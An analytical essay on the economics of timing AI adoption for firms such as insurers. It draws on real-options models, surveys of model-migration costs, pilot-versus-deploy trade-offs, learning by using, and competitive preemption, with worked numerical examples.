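In Balcer and Lippman's *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology* (1984), a firm knows what today's technology is worth but not when a better one will appear, and it buys once it lags far enough behind. The firm may also go back to a technology it passed over, because its expectations change as time passes without an advance. According to Hoppe, Balcer and Lippman found that the announcement of a new discovery can delay adoption of existing technology. So insurers might build on an AI model they had skipped if there is a long gap between releases, but hold off if a developer hints at its next model.

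Faster change need not increase the lag at which the firm buys, as the counterexample by Kornish showed.

In the model of Farzin and colleagues, as Hoppe describes it, technology may improve or stay the same but never gets worse. A simplified version with equal improvements shows what faster arrivals do. As in the earlier model of a firm that can adopt only once, the system costs I and the discount rate is r. But the yearly benefit available, b, now rises by *a* with each release, and λ releases arrive in an average year. Adopting now gains b/r − I. Adopting at the next release gains (b + a)/r − I, which the firm must multiply by λ/(λ + r) to allow for the uncertain delay. Adopting now is at least as good when b reaches

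rI + λa/r.

The release rate and the size of each improvement affect the threshold only through λa, the average progress per year. The threshold would be the same if the benefit rose steadily by that amount each year. In this model, the random timing of releases doesn't delay adoption any further, because no release can make the project worse and so the firm never benefits from being able to cancel the project.

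Faster releases raise the threshold, but the yearly benefit also reaches any given level sooner. Suppose the system again costs $1 million and the discount rate is 10%, so the firm would break even at $100,000 a year without further progress. If each release adds $50,000 to the yearly benefit, the threshold is $350,000 a year when releases arrive on average every two years, and $600,000 when they arrive on average every year.

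| Yearly benefit available today | Average wait, one release every two years | Average wait, one release a year |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 (already profitable) | 8 years | 9 years |
| $50,000 (not yet profitable) | 12 years | 11 years |

Faster progress thus delays the profitable project and speeds up the unprofitable one. Studies can therefore agree that faster arrivals raise the threshold and still disagree about whether adoption happens later. (The waits are so long because the firm gets only one chance to adopt.)

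A firm that can buy more than once has more ways to respond to uncertainty. *Investment in technological innovations* (Grenadier and Weiss, 1997) models a series of innovations whose arrival and profitability are uncertain, and finds four strategies. A compulsive firm buys every innovation. A buy-and-hold firm buys the current innovation and keeps it. A leapfrog firm skips the current innovation and buys the next. A laggard waits for the next innovation to arrive and then buys the older one.

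Leapfrogging was the best plan in the original three-year example if the insurer had to rebuild everything. A laggard would run the older model for only two years, saving $1.6 million, so it would do worse than the leapfrogger even if its integration were free. Being a laggard makes more sense for a machine whose price falls sharply when its successor appears. A price cut on an old AI model would help the insurer less, because most of the insurer's cost is integration.

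Grenadier and Weiss also assumed that adopting today's innovation helps a firm benefit from later ones. If so, when innovations arrive faster, the insurer has less time to earn back what it spent on today's system, but its experience becomes useful sooner.

In *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthrough* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2021), the possibility of a breakthrough always raises the return that a firm should require from today's technology, and a more valuable breakthrough leads to a longer delay. A firm in this model that invests in today's technology gives up the breakthrough, so a better breakthrough is worse news for it. The result is therefore consistent with the bad news principle, under which the size of good news is irrelevant. Hoppe reports a similar result by Weiss, in which a firm that expects larger improvements is more likely to suspend its decision about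 the technology now on sale.

Décamps and colleagues assumed that developers produce a breakthrough only when demand in the buyer's industry is strong enough to pay for it. The buyer therefore commits to today's technology after its market has started to decline and a breakthrough looks more distant. The assumption is plausible for airlines and aircraft makers, but less so for insurers and AI companies, because AI companies sell the same models to many industries. Décamps and colleagues also thought the link between demand in the buyer's industry and breakthroughs mattered less for general-purpose technologies.

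Firms may also wait for a new technology to mature. Hoppe's survey describes how long American steelmakers took to adopt the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance developed in 1949. No major US producer adopted it until 1964, and it accounted for 12.2% of the country's steel capacity in 1968 and 80% by 1980. Doraszelski argued that expected refinements may explain such lags. A fifteen-year delay could also have many other causes.

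### Do uncertain firms invest less?

A US Census Bureau survey of about 25,000 manufacturing plants measured how uncertain their managers were. A two-standard-deviation increase in uncertainty was associated with about 6% less investment. Employment and sales also grew more slowly at plants with more uncertain managers. But these plants used more rented capital and temporary workers, which a firm can give up easily.

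This correlation does not prove that uncertainty reduced investment, because a plant that is losing customers may be both unsure of its future and short of money. The rentals are harder to explain that way, since a plant that expected less business would probably rent fewer machines too. Real-options theory predicts this shift toward commitments that are easy to end. The insurer could do something similar by letting staff use AI by subscription while it puts off rebuilding its claims process. The survey covered manufacturing, though, and cannot show how firms respond to uncertainty about future AI models.

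Other evidence supports the theory. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* reports that uncertainty reduced investment in a sample of US manufacturing firms, although theory alone does not determine the direction of the effect. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared Canadian copper mines' decisions to add capacity with the copper price at which the theory predicts they should invest. The theory explained the timing and size of the investments well. This test is more direct, but copper mining is an unusually suitable case because mining companies can follow the market price of what they sell.

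### When the theory applies to a real firm

Tewari cites three conditions from Adner and Levinthal for a genuine option to invest later. The firm must have a credible right to invest, a limit on its losses and a meaningful decision to make later. If an insurer has no plan to reconsider and no idea what would change its mind, it is putting off the decision rather than keeping its options open.

The opportunity may also disappear, for instance because a rival takes the customers. McDonald and Siegel showed that this risk lowers the threshold in the same way as a higher interest rate. With a 4% interest rate, 20% volatility and no average growth apart from this risk, a 10% yearly chance of losing the opportunity cuts the threshold from 2.0 to about 1.5 times the cost.

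The standard result that a project should be worth twice its cost before a firm invests also doesn't apply easily to AI. It assumes a 4% payout rate, which suits an asset like an office building that earns a small part of its value each year and lasts for decades. An insurer that expects to replace its claims system on a fixed date three years from now loses much more by waiting. If a year's delay loses 40% of the project's value, then at 40% volatility the project needs to be worth only about 1.2 times its cost to justify investing now, compared with 3.7 times at a 4% payout rate.

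Managers would also struggle to put numbers into the formula. No market sets a daily price for an automated claims process, so the insurer cannot measure its volatility the way a mining company can measure copper's. Reasonable guesses might range from 20% to 40%, and using the higher figure instead of the lower one nearly doubles the threshold in the original example.

Many firms use a simpler test, the payback period, which is the time an investment takes to earn back its cost. *Payback Without Apology* argues that this test can be a sensible intuitive response to real costs and benefits, because projects that pay back slowly should have to clear a higher threshold. Finance textbooks criticise it for ignoring interest and everything the project earns after the payback period. The smaller insurer could apply the test to its rework cost. Today's system takes fifteen months to earn the cost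 of a full rebuild, so managers would mainly have to judge whether a model worth rebuilding for is likely to arrive within that time.

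## How much of an AI system survives a change of model?

The results of most of the examples so far have depended on the rework cost, and all the figures for it were invented. For example, the smaller insurer should deploy at once if it can reuse half of its work, but wait a year if it can reuse none. Firms have now changed models often enough to give some idea of what they can reuse.

Many of them had no choice, because a firm usually rents its model and the developer eventually switches it off. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing companies' AI systems, says this happens within twelve to eighteen months of general release. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its main models and Anthropic at least 60 days (Kim, *When the Model Retires*, 2026). An insurer that deploys now will have to replace its model within a year or two, even if it would rather keep the old one. If it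 deploys a year later, it will still have to replace models, but probably one time fewer.

### What carries over

| Part of the system | What tends to happen when the model changes |
|---|---|
| Cleaned records and links to the firm's databases | Carry over |
| Test cases with known right answers | Carry over, but the firm has to run them again |
| Prompts | Mostly carry over, but all need retesting and some need rewriting |
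| Code that sends requests and handles replies | Needs small edits, or a rewrite if the developer withdraws the interface |
| Code that works around the old model's weaknesses | May become useless |
| Fine-tuning | Lost, though the training examples carry over |
| Redesigned work | Carries over until the new model can do more of the job |
| Staff skill | Partly carries over |

A prompt is the written instruction that a system sends to the model with its input, such as a claim file. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, the software company Verint, replaced the model in a question-answering system for customer-service staff. The system handles 5.3 million chats a month and ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic was about to retire. The team gave the old prompt to eleven other models. Two could not reliably put their answers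 into the format that Verint's software needs. Another, Qwen3-32B, could do so only after the team added examples to the prompt, but it became the main replacement. It was right about ten percentage points more often than Haiku on Verint's own test questions (90% interval: 4 to 16 points), and it cost less.

The team also tried to improve the prompt for a different replacement model, by hand and with two automatic tools. None of the new versions was clearly better than the prompt written for Haiku. This is encouraging for anyone worried about rework, although answering questions from supplied documents is simpler than settling an insurance claim.

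However, a new model can have higher average accuracy than the old one and still fail on some cases that the old one got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports this finding from a study of six model updates and six benchmarks. No single measure, such as the new model's confidence, reliably identified these new failures.

A newer model can fail on many cases that the old one handled correctly. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models on judging how relevant documents were to a search. With an unchanged prompt, Qwen 3.0 got wrong 22.6% of the judgements that Qwen 2.5 had got right. This rate was 6.7% when Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3 under one prompt, but a second prompt gave much higher rates for nearly every family of models. If an insurer's old model had settled 9,000 test claims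 correctly, a rate of 6.7% would mean about 600 new errors, even if the total number of correct answers rose.

The insurer therefore has to retest everything, which may be a lot. *AI Assurance* gives the example of a system that passes each question through five prompts, used to check it for safety, identify what the user wants, rewrite the query, produce an answer and format the answer.

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a firm's own examples, and the result does not transfer to the next model. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports that PayPal fine-tuned a small model for a shopping agent that was still in internal testing. Accuracy improved, but not enough. PayPal later decided to fine-tune less. Ren Zhang, its head of AI product, explained that fine-tuning takes a specialist team, which has to repeat the work for each new model.

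The code around a model is harder to classify. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of the software company Box, told Marshall that engineers tailor this code to the model they start with, and that a newer model may behave differently inside it. Box now tests models and code together. Sometimes the model's developer also withdraws the interface. OpenAI shut down its Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, in August 2026, and Kim points out that moving off it meant rewriting code, not just changing a model's name.

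Tests survive best, and they make the next change easier. At Verint, three people graded 146 answers by hand to check how far they could trust automatic grading, which they need to do only once for each set of test questions. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the first change of model at the software company Tursio took a couple of months. Tursio then built a set of tests to find the prompts that fail on a new model and wrote a guide to fixing them. With these, a change takes a couple of weeks. A firm that waits avoids the slow first change but misses the practice it would have gained.

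Redesigned work and staff skill are the largest and least measured investments. If the large insurer has merged two claims departments, a new model gives it no reason to separate them. Adjusters will still need to know how to check a repair estimate against a policy, but those who have learned that the current model misreads handwritten invoices will have to learn the new model's weak points. If the new model reads invoices perfectly, the insurer may want to remove the invoice check and redesign the work again.

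### How long a swap takes

In October 2026, the news site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. According to Marshall, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system within the past year while keeping the application around it. Of those, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of engineering beyond changing the model itself, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% said it took almost no work.

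The extra work did not always succeed. Of the respondents whose companies had swapped models, 45% said that performance fell and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the old model. The other 55% said the new model did at least as well. Since 70% needed weeks of work, at least 25% must have needed weeks for a swap that turned out well.

These figures are rough. Marshall (2026) reports in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* that the same monthly survey had 169 qualified respondents in August. They were self-selected and came disproportionately from mid-sized companies outside the technology industry. If the October sample was similar in size, about 80 people described a swap, so the 70% figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The mix of respondents also changes. The most popular platform for running AI agents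 was Microsoft's in spring, Anthropic's in June, Microsoft's again in July and OpenAI's in August, and Marshall warns against reading this as a trend.

The survey could also overstate or understate how hard it is to swap models. VentureBeat did not ask why companies swapped, and some probably moved to a smaller model to save money, in which case a fall in performance would be expected. Companies that expected a difficult swap may never have tried one. A survey by the investment firm a16z, *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, found that many of OpenAI's customers still use older models because these work well enough, and that the cost of switching is rising.

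Independent evidence comes from Kim, who searched open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved them off models and services that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired or was about to retire. The search found 5,139 such changes across 4,544 projects. For models already switched off, the size of the change depended mainly on how the project used the model.

| How the project used the model | Median lines of code added |
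|---|---|
| Prompts only | 6 |
| An agent that calls other tools | 63 |
| Retrieval (the system looks up documents for the model) | 155 |
| Fine-tuning | 693 |

Simple projects were 78% of the total, and only 62 projects used fine-tuning. In a smaller sample that two researchers had checked by hand, the medians for the three more complex kinds of project ranged from 224 to 411 lines, so the gap between simple and complex projects is more certain than the ranking of the complex ones.

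The figures of six lines of code and several weeks of engineering can both be right. Most of these projects just replaced the old model's name with a new one, and only 11% added any testing code. An insurer that pays claims can't skip testing the way a hobby project can. Most of the time reported in VentureBeat's survey may have been spent finding out what the new model did differently. Kim also estimates that 82% of genuine changes came after the old model's shutdown date, so many of these developers were doing the minimum to get a broken program working again.

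A month of engineering is small compared with the large insurer's eighteen-month project. If a swap took a month or two, the rework cost would be far below the 40% assumed at the start, and in most of the examples the insurer should build now. But both sources measure only the work of keeping an existing application running on a new model. If the insurer wants the new model to handle disputed house fires, which its old process sent to a person, it has to redesign that process. VentureBeat's survey question didn't cover that work, since it was limited to swaps that left the application in place.

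### Deploying, piloting and waiting

An installed system's modularity is how far it can take in a better AI model without new integration investment. Tewari models modularity as upgrade capture (ρ), the fixed share of later progress that a deployed system captures.

The model has two periods. The quality of the best AI is 1 today and M in the next period, where M is uncertain but averages 1.8. In each period that the firm runs a system, it earns its skill at using AI multiplied by the quality of the AI it has access to. In Tewari's example, the firm starts with a skill of 0.8, full deployment costs 2, and money in the next period is worth 95% as much as money now. The firm has three options.

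- **Deploy.** The firm pays 2 and earns 0.8 at once. Running the system raises its skill to 1.0, so in the next period it earns 1 + ρ(M − 1).
- **Pilot.** The firm pays 0.12 for a limited trial, which earns nothing but raises its skill to 1.2. After seeing M, it pays 2 to deploy if that is profitable and otherwise stops.
- **Wait.** The firm pays nothing and its skill stays at 0.8. After seeing M, it has the same choice.

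On average, deploying is worth 0.8 − 2 + 0.95 × (1 + 0.8ρ), which simplifies to −0.25 + 0.76ρ. The other two values do not depend on ρ, because the firm has not yet built anything that could become outdated.

| Upgrade capture | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| ρ = 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |

The firm should run a pilot if its system would capture little of the improvement, and deploy if it would capture most of it. The two options are equally good when ρ is about 0.48.

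Waiting is worth so little because better AI alone rarely makes deployment profitable for this firm. With a skill of 0.8, the firm needs M to exceed 2.5, and the chance of that is about 5%. After a pilot, it needs M to exceed only 1.67, and the chance rises to about 57%. Tewari calls this policy "pilot early, commit late". The firm spends a little now on skills it can use with any model, and puts off the large sunk cost until it has seen what the next models can do.

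A pilot is worth its cost only if what the firm learns stays useful after the model is replaced. The large insurer could try a model on a few thousand old windscreen claims. It would learn which records are missing, which cases need an adjuster's judgement and how to tell a good decision from a bad one, all of which would help with the next model. But the model's exact score on those claims would soon be out of date. Tewari adds that the firm should decide beforehand which results would lead it to deploy or stop, since a pilot can otherwise go on costing money indefinitely.

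Faster progress raises the value of both waiting and deploying. Tewari shows that waiting gains more if

k × (chance that the firm would deploy next period) > ρ × (k + d),

where k is the firm's present skill and d is the skill it would gain by deploying. A firm that waits benefits from better AI only if it later deploys, and a firm that has deployed benefits only to the extent that its system captures the improvement. If deployment taught the firm nothing, the condition would be that the chance of deploying later exceeds ρ.

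In the example, the left side is 0.8 × 5%, or about 0.04, and the right side is ρ. So even when ρ is 0.2, slightly faster progress favours deploying over waiting. The corresponding figure for a pilot is 1.2 × 57%, or about 0.69, so slightly faster progress favours a pilot over deploying when ρ is 0.2 but not when it is 0.8. Large improvements, however, favour waiting over deploying. If expected quality rises from 1.8 to 2.4 with ρ at 0.2, the value of waiting increases by 0.146, that of deploying by 0.114 and that of a pilot by 0.609.

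### How far the model can be trusted

Tewari chose the numbers to illustrate the three policies, not as estimates, and some of the choices matter a great deal. With ρ at 0.2 and an expected quality of 1.8, deployment loses money, so the firm is not postponing a profitable project. An expected quality of 2.4 gives a better example of postponement, because deploying is then profitable, at 0.016, but a pilot is worth more, at 0.726.

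The pilot is also good value, because it costs 6% as much as full deployment and the firm learns twice as much from it. If the firm learned only as much from the pilot as from deployment, the pilot would be worth about −0.045 at an expected quality of 1.8, and the firm would do better to wait. Firms usually learn things in daily operation that a trial doesn't show them, such as how customers react to a refusal, so the case for piloting is usually weaker than the table suggests.

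A more basic problem is that a firm can never pay to rebuild after deploying, which biases the comparison against deploying. Suppose the firm could see M and then buy an upgrade that gave it the full quality of the new AI. With ρ at 0.2, deploying would beat waiting if the upgrade cost a little under a third as much as the original deployment, and would beat the pilot if it cost less than about 22% as much. At half the original cost, the upgrade would rarely be worth buying and the pilot would remain best.

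The same restriction explains why greater uncertainty doesn't change the value of deploying in Tewari's model. A firm that can upgrade will do so if the new AI is very good and won't if it is disappointing, so the firm gains more from good surprises than it loses from bad ones. If the upgrade costs 22% as much as the original deployment, doubling the spread parameter for future quality adds about 0.07 to the value of deploying and about 0.14 to the value of a pilot. Greater uncertainty therefore still raises the value of a pilot relative to deploying, but by less than in Tewari's model.

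The model assumes that modularity is free, but real firms have to pay for it. In the example, raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.8 improves the firm's best result from 0.117 to 0.358, so the firm would benefit from paying up to 0.241 for that increase, or 12% of the cost of deployment. One common method is to send every request through an intermediate layer of software, so that engineers can change models in one place. Kim found that projects that added such a layer while changing models wrote a median of 164 lines of code.

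It is unclear how much work the layer saves. Kim concludes that it makes later changes smaller, but projects that already had one added a median of 20 lines, compared with 8 for projects that had none. More complex projects are probably more likely to have the layer, which would hide any saving. The layer lets the insurer connect a new model in minutes, but the insurer still has the harder job of finding out whether that model pays the right claims. Good tests may therefore do more than flexible connections to make a system modular.

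The model ends after two periods, so a firm that commits late never sees its system become outdated. A longer model would show this, and would let the firm run several pilots or deploy the system for windscreen claims while testing it on house fire claims. Tewari acknowledges these limits. Tewari may also hold investments that the paper's themes affect, and an investor in AI and business software benefits when firms pay for pilots and modular systems. But the algebra is easy to check, and the weak points are in the assumptions, all of which Tewari states.

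### If AI makes integration cheaper

Better models might also reduce the cost of integration by writing the connecting code, rewriting old prompts or reading records that staff now have to clean up first. This would lower the cost of rework, which seems to favor deploying now, but it would also lower the cost of a first system for a firm that waited.

There is some evidence that building software is getting cheaper. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build it with AI coding tools (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). That figure doesn't measure how much they saved. Kim found that 43% of the changes credited an AI coding assistant as co-author, but did not test whether those changes went faster. The evidence is weaker for prompts. *Prompt Migration* proposes that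 a language model could rewrite failing prompts, but when Casey and colleagues tried automatic rewriting, it brought no clear gain.

Newer models may also need less custom work. In a16z's survey, 54% of respondents said reasoning models had sped up their adoption of AI, and their reasons included less prompt engineering and better integration with internal systems. If the insurer's model loses track of long files, the insurer might need software to split each file and combine the results. If the next model can read a whole file at once, that software becomes redundant, as Mollick's tools for building business games did. The insurer would not have to rebuild the software, but it would have avoided paying for it by waiting.

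The smaller insurer's figures show how these effects combine. Its first system costs $1.0 million, and half of the work is reusable. If it deploys now, it pays $1.0 million this year and the cost of redoing the other half next year. If it waits, it pays for both halves next year, at next year's prices. The cost of the half that needs redoing appears in both plans, so it cancels out. Deploying now therefore costs extra by

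$1.0 million − next year's cost of the reusable half.

Under the interim-saving rule, the insurer should deploy now if this is less than the $0.8 million that today's model would save in the first year.

| What happens to integration costs | Extra cost of deploying now | Better plan |
|---|---|---|
| They stay the same | $0.5m | Deploy |
| Next year, only the work that needs redoing gets cheaper | $0.5m | Deploy |
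| Next year, all the work costs half as much | $0.75m | Deploy, barely |
| Next year, all the work costs a quarter as much | $0.875m | Wait |
| All the work has already become half as expensive | $0.25m | Deploy |

Costs that have already fallen favour deploying now. An expected fall favours waiting only to the extent that it affects the reusable work, and otherwise makes no difference. If nothing were reusable, deploying now would cost an extra $1.0 million, however cheap next year's rebuild became.

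Coding tools mainly reduce the cost of software and prompts, much of which needs redoing anyway, so expecting better ones is not much of a reason to wait. Cleaned claims records can be reused, which is a reason to clean them early. But if next year's model could work from the uncleaned files, the insurer would have paid people for months of unnecessary work. Before cleaning everything, the insurer could test the current model on a few hundred uncleaned files to see how many it already gets right.

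## What does a firm lose by waiting?

So far the main cost of waiting has been the lost savings from today's system. A firm that waits may also learn less than one that deploys, lose customers to a faster rival, or find that its suppliers keep most of the gain from a better product. Even a small extra cost could change the smaller insurer's decision, because waiting is better than deploying now by only $0.2 million if the insurer would have to rebuild everything for the next model.

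### Learning by using

People discover some things about a technology only by using it. Rosenberg called this learning by using. His example was the jet engine, which after a decade in service may cost only 30% as much to maintain as it did at first (recounted in von Hippel and Tyre, 1995, *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*).

Von Hippel and Tyre studied why users can't find such problems before they start using a machine. They looked at two machines that a computer manufacturer had built for its own circuit-board factories. Users met 27 problems serious enough to need repair, 22 of which neither they nor the designers had expected. For example, one machine's camera failed on light yellow boards. The factory staff knew that boards came in different colours, but the samples they had sent to the designers happened to be green. In ten of the 22 cases, the designers already had the relevant information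 but had not realised it mattered. In seven others, the information did not exist until the machine was in use.

The study excluded problems that the designers had found and fixed before installation, so it can't show what share of problems a trial would catch. But it shows how a pilot can mislead. An insurer that happens to test a model only on typed invoices won't learn how well it reads handwritten ones.

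Experience with one technology may also make the next one easier to adopt. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used that term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially, and argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may therefore never return to it, which they called lockout. It may know too little to notice when the field becomes important, and if it does notice, catching up has become more expensive. Hiring experts or consultants only partly solves this, because much of the necessary knowledge is about the firm's own routines.

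Cohen and Levinthal wrote mainly about research and development, and they expected a firm's own research to matter less where outside knowledge is easy to absorb. Using a model that follows instructions in plain English takes less background knowledge than manufacturing semiconductors, so lockout is probably a smaller danger for an insurer than for a chipmaker.

Mollick, on One Useful Thing, called the same danger a learning trap. Someone who leaves a task until AI can do it never learns enough about the task to direct the AI. Waiting without using AI also makes it harder to judge how long to wait. Mollick thought anyone who had spent less than ten hours trying to work with GPT-4 would have a much poorer sense of its limits and of how AI was advancing.

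Some evidence suggests that people get better results from AI with experience. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) compared people who had signed up for its model Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users had successful conversations about five percentage points more often, or about three points more often when both groups were doing the same kind of task. They may have learned from experience, but it is also possible that people who got poor results had stopped using Claude, or that early users were more skilled from the start. Claude judged which conversations had succeeded, and Anthropic benefits if customers believe they should start early. The gap is also fairly small. Verint gained about ten points of accuracy just by changing models, although on a different measure.

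In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which people taught themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. The model helped on average, but the gains depended on how well people could draw out, filter and check its answers, not on their grades or prior knowledge. Those who did this badly gained little or did worse. The experiment shows that this skill matters, but it does not show that the skill takes months of practice to learn. Giving participants concept maps narrowed the differences between them, so a firm that starts late might partly catch up by copying a good procedure.

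### Letting others learn first

Experience can also hold a firm back. *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models a user who gets better at a technology with practice but loses some of that expertise when switching to a new one, and loses more when the leap is bigger. A skilled user may therefore stay with the old technology for good and eventually be overtaken by a less skilled user who keeps switching.

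Suppose an experienced insurer saves $1.0 million a year with its present system, and a beginner would save $0.7 million with the same one. A new system would save either of them $0.9 million in its first year and $1.3 million a year after that. Ignoring switching costs, the beginner gains from the new system at once, while the experienced insurer saves $0.1 million less in the first year. It will switch if its managers look two years ahead, but if they look only one year ahead, it will keep its present system and fall behind. In this example, experience holds back only a short-sighted firm, though a greater loss of skill could deter a patient one too.

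A firm can also let others pay for the lessons. In the earlier example of an uncertain system, investing at once gained the smaller insurer $0.1 million on average, while waiting for other insurers' results gained $0.3 million. That works only if some other insurer goes first. Suppose there are just two, neither can count on the other to start, and a year's delay reduces the value of any gain by 10%. Let p be the chance that the other insurer starts in a given year. Waiting is then exactly as good as investing if

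0.9 × [0.3p + 0.1(1 − p)] = 0.1,

which gives p = 1/18. If both insurers start with that probability each year, more than eight years will pass on average before either does. An insurer with nobody to learn from would start immediately.

Economists call this a waiting game. Hoppe describes a version by Mariotti in which there is some chance that no firm ever adopts. Real firms are less alike than the two insurers, so the one with the most to gain will often adopt first. Outsiders also learn less than these models assume. They can see that a rival now pays claims within an hour, but not which tests it ran or which cases it still sends to a person.

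Hoppe reports a study by Weiss in which printed-circuit-board manufacturers with more skill and knowledge were less inclined to adopt a new assembly process early. They were better at searching for information, so waiting was more useful to them.

### Racing a rival

If a rival is considering the same project, the insurer may be unable to wait as long as it would like. Suppose two insurers could each use AI to offer a new service, such as settling claims within an hour for an extra fee. Integration costs $6.0 million today, but this will fall to $2.0 million over four years and then stay there. An insurer earns $1.0 million a year while it alone offers the service and $0.3 million a year once both do. The market for the service will last another fourteen years. Whichever insurer goes second should wait until year four, when integration is cheapest.

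| When the first insurer starts | What it pays | Its net gain | Net gain of the second insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $6.0m | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| Year 1 | $4.4m | $1.6m | $1.0m |
| Year 2 | $3.2m | $1.8m | $1.0m |
| Year 3 | $2.4m | $1.6m | $1.0m |
| Year 4 (both start) | $2.0m | $1.0m | $1.0m |

An insurer with no rival would start in year two, because until then the cost falls each year by more than the $1.0 million the insurer gives up by waiting. After that, the cost falls by less than $1.0 million a year.

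When two insurers compete, each wants to be the one that starts in year two. But if one plans to do so, the other can start slightly earlier and still gain more than it would by going second, which gives the first a reason to start earlier still. This continues until going first is worth no more than going second, which in the example means starting today. The insurer that goes first then pays $6.0 million instead of $3.2 million and loses the $0.8 million it would have gained by waiting two years.

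Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole published this argument in 1985. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg 2015) explains that in their model the cost of adoption falls over time, which gives both firms a reason to delay, yet each tries to adopt first to gain a temporary monopoly. They race because neither can commit to a later date. The race is also dangerous because each insurer would lose $1.8 million if both started today. In Fudenberg and Tirole's solution, chance decides which firm goes first.

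Competition may not eliminate all the value of waiting. Hoppe cites Hendricks's finding that firms race less hard when they are unsure of a rival's capabilities, and Riordan's finding that price and entry regulation can also slow the race. Both findings seem likely to apply to insurance.

More importantly, the first firm to deploy must win something its rivals can't quickly copy. Tewari lists customer access, data rights, distribution, influence over standards and scarce implementation capacity. In Tewari's example with low upgrade capture, full deployment costs 2 and is worth 0.215 less than a pilot. If a rival would take business worth more than 0.215 whether the firm piloted or waited, the firm should deploy fully at once.

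Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, doubts that most AI projects give a firm a lasting advantage, because older capabilities soon become cheap enough for every competitor to buy. An insurer that automates windscreen claims will cut its costs, but its rivals can soon do the same.

The evidence on whether rivalry speeds adoption is mixed. Hoppe reports that Genesove studied American daily newspapers between 1964 and 1967 and found that where one of a town's two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt offset printing. This suggests that competition had been speeding up adoption. In a study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain, however, Karshenas and Stoneman found little sign that a firm's timing depended on how many others had already adopted or on its place in the order of adoption.

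### When it is better to go second

Now suppose the two insurers no longer know that their new service will work, and the first insurer's attempt will show both of them whether it does. The first pays for integration either way, while the second pays only if the service works. If the chance of success is p, an insurer that goes first, starting in year two, gains an average of 5.0p − 3.2 million dollars, and one that goes second gains an average of 1.0p million. These gains are equal when p is 80%. Below that, going second is better whatever date the first insurer starts, so each would rather wait for the other.

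Hoppe proved a general version of this result. Firms race to be first if success is likely enough, but otherwise what a follower learns from the first firm is worth more than a temporary monopoly. So an insurer risks more by letting a rival go first in automating simple claims, which it knows AI can handle, than in automating claims for disputed house fires.

A firm that waits may also offer a better product. Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube modeled a market in which the quality a firm can offer rises until it enters. If quality improves at no cost to the firms, they still race to enter, because having the market to themselves for a while is worth more than having the better product later. If improving quality requires heavy research spending, the firm that enters second does better. Insurers get better AI without paying for the research, so their position is closer to the first case.

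Studies of product launches have found advantages in entering late. Hoppe reports that Golder and Tellis studied 50 markets and found that later entrants were more successful on average and almost half of the pioneers failed. Earlier research had left out the failed pioneers, which made going first look safer than it was. A claims system that customers never see is rather different from a new product, though. *Quick or Persistent?* (2015) adds that firms often can't tell in advance whether the first or second mover in a market will do better.

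### How sellers respond

Even without rivals, a firm may gain less than it expects from waiting, because sellers can charge more for a better product. In *Technology Adoption with Multiple Alternative Designs and the Option to Wait*, Cabral and Dezső (2006) modelled two sellers whose competing designs improve at random. In each period the sellers set their prices, and a single buyer either waits or commits permanently to one design, at a price that includes all later versions. They found that the buyer adopts the leading design as soon as it is worth having, even though waiting would show which design is improving faster.

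Suppose two suppliers offer equally good claims systems, and each system has a 75% chance of a major improvement within a year. From next year on, an improved system would be worth $6 million to an insurer and an unimproved one $2 million. Buying now would save the insurer an additional $0.2 million this year. Supplying one more customer costs the suppliers nothing, so while their systems are equally good, competition pushes the price to zero.

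Buying now is worth an expected $5.2 million to the insurer. If it waits and only one system improves, that system's supplier can charge $4 million, the difference in value between the two systems. That leaves the insurer with $2 million, the same as if neither had improved. It keeps the full $6 million only if both improve and their suppliers compete again. The chance of that is 56%, so waiting is worth an expected $4.25 million, less than buying now, and the insurer should buy now.

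Early adoption makes the insurer and the suppliers worse off as a group. The chance that at least one system improves is 94%, so waiting would create $5.75 million of value for the group. But the suppliers can't commit to sharing it. Even if one supplier promised to keep its price at zero, waiting would be worth $5.0 million to the insurer, which is still less than buying now.

With a third supplier, waiting is worth more than buying now. The chance that at least two systems improve is 84%, which makes waiting worth about $5.4 million. Cabral and Dezső likewise found that a buyer facing three sellers may wait if improvements are valuable enough and the buyer is patient. Their result for two sellers also depends on the buyer having to commit to one design.

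The two-seller case is a poor fit for AI models because several developers compete to supply them and customers can switch. Watkins reports that by mid-2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only months behind the best proprietary ones. This limits what any developer can charge for a capability that others have matched. The price of a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, so buyers have kept much of the gain from progress. Cabral and Dezső's result is more likely to apply to specialised software, such as when only two claims systems work with the insurer's policy database.

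Lower token prices are still a poor reason to wait, because tokens are only a small part of what the large insurer would spend. Prices for the newest AI also don't necessarily fall. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in 2021, and Watkins notes that the company's first reasoning model launched at the same price.

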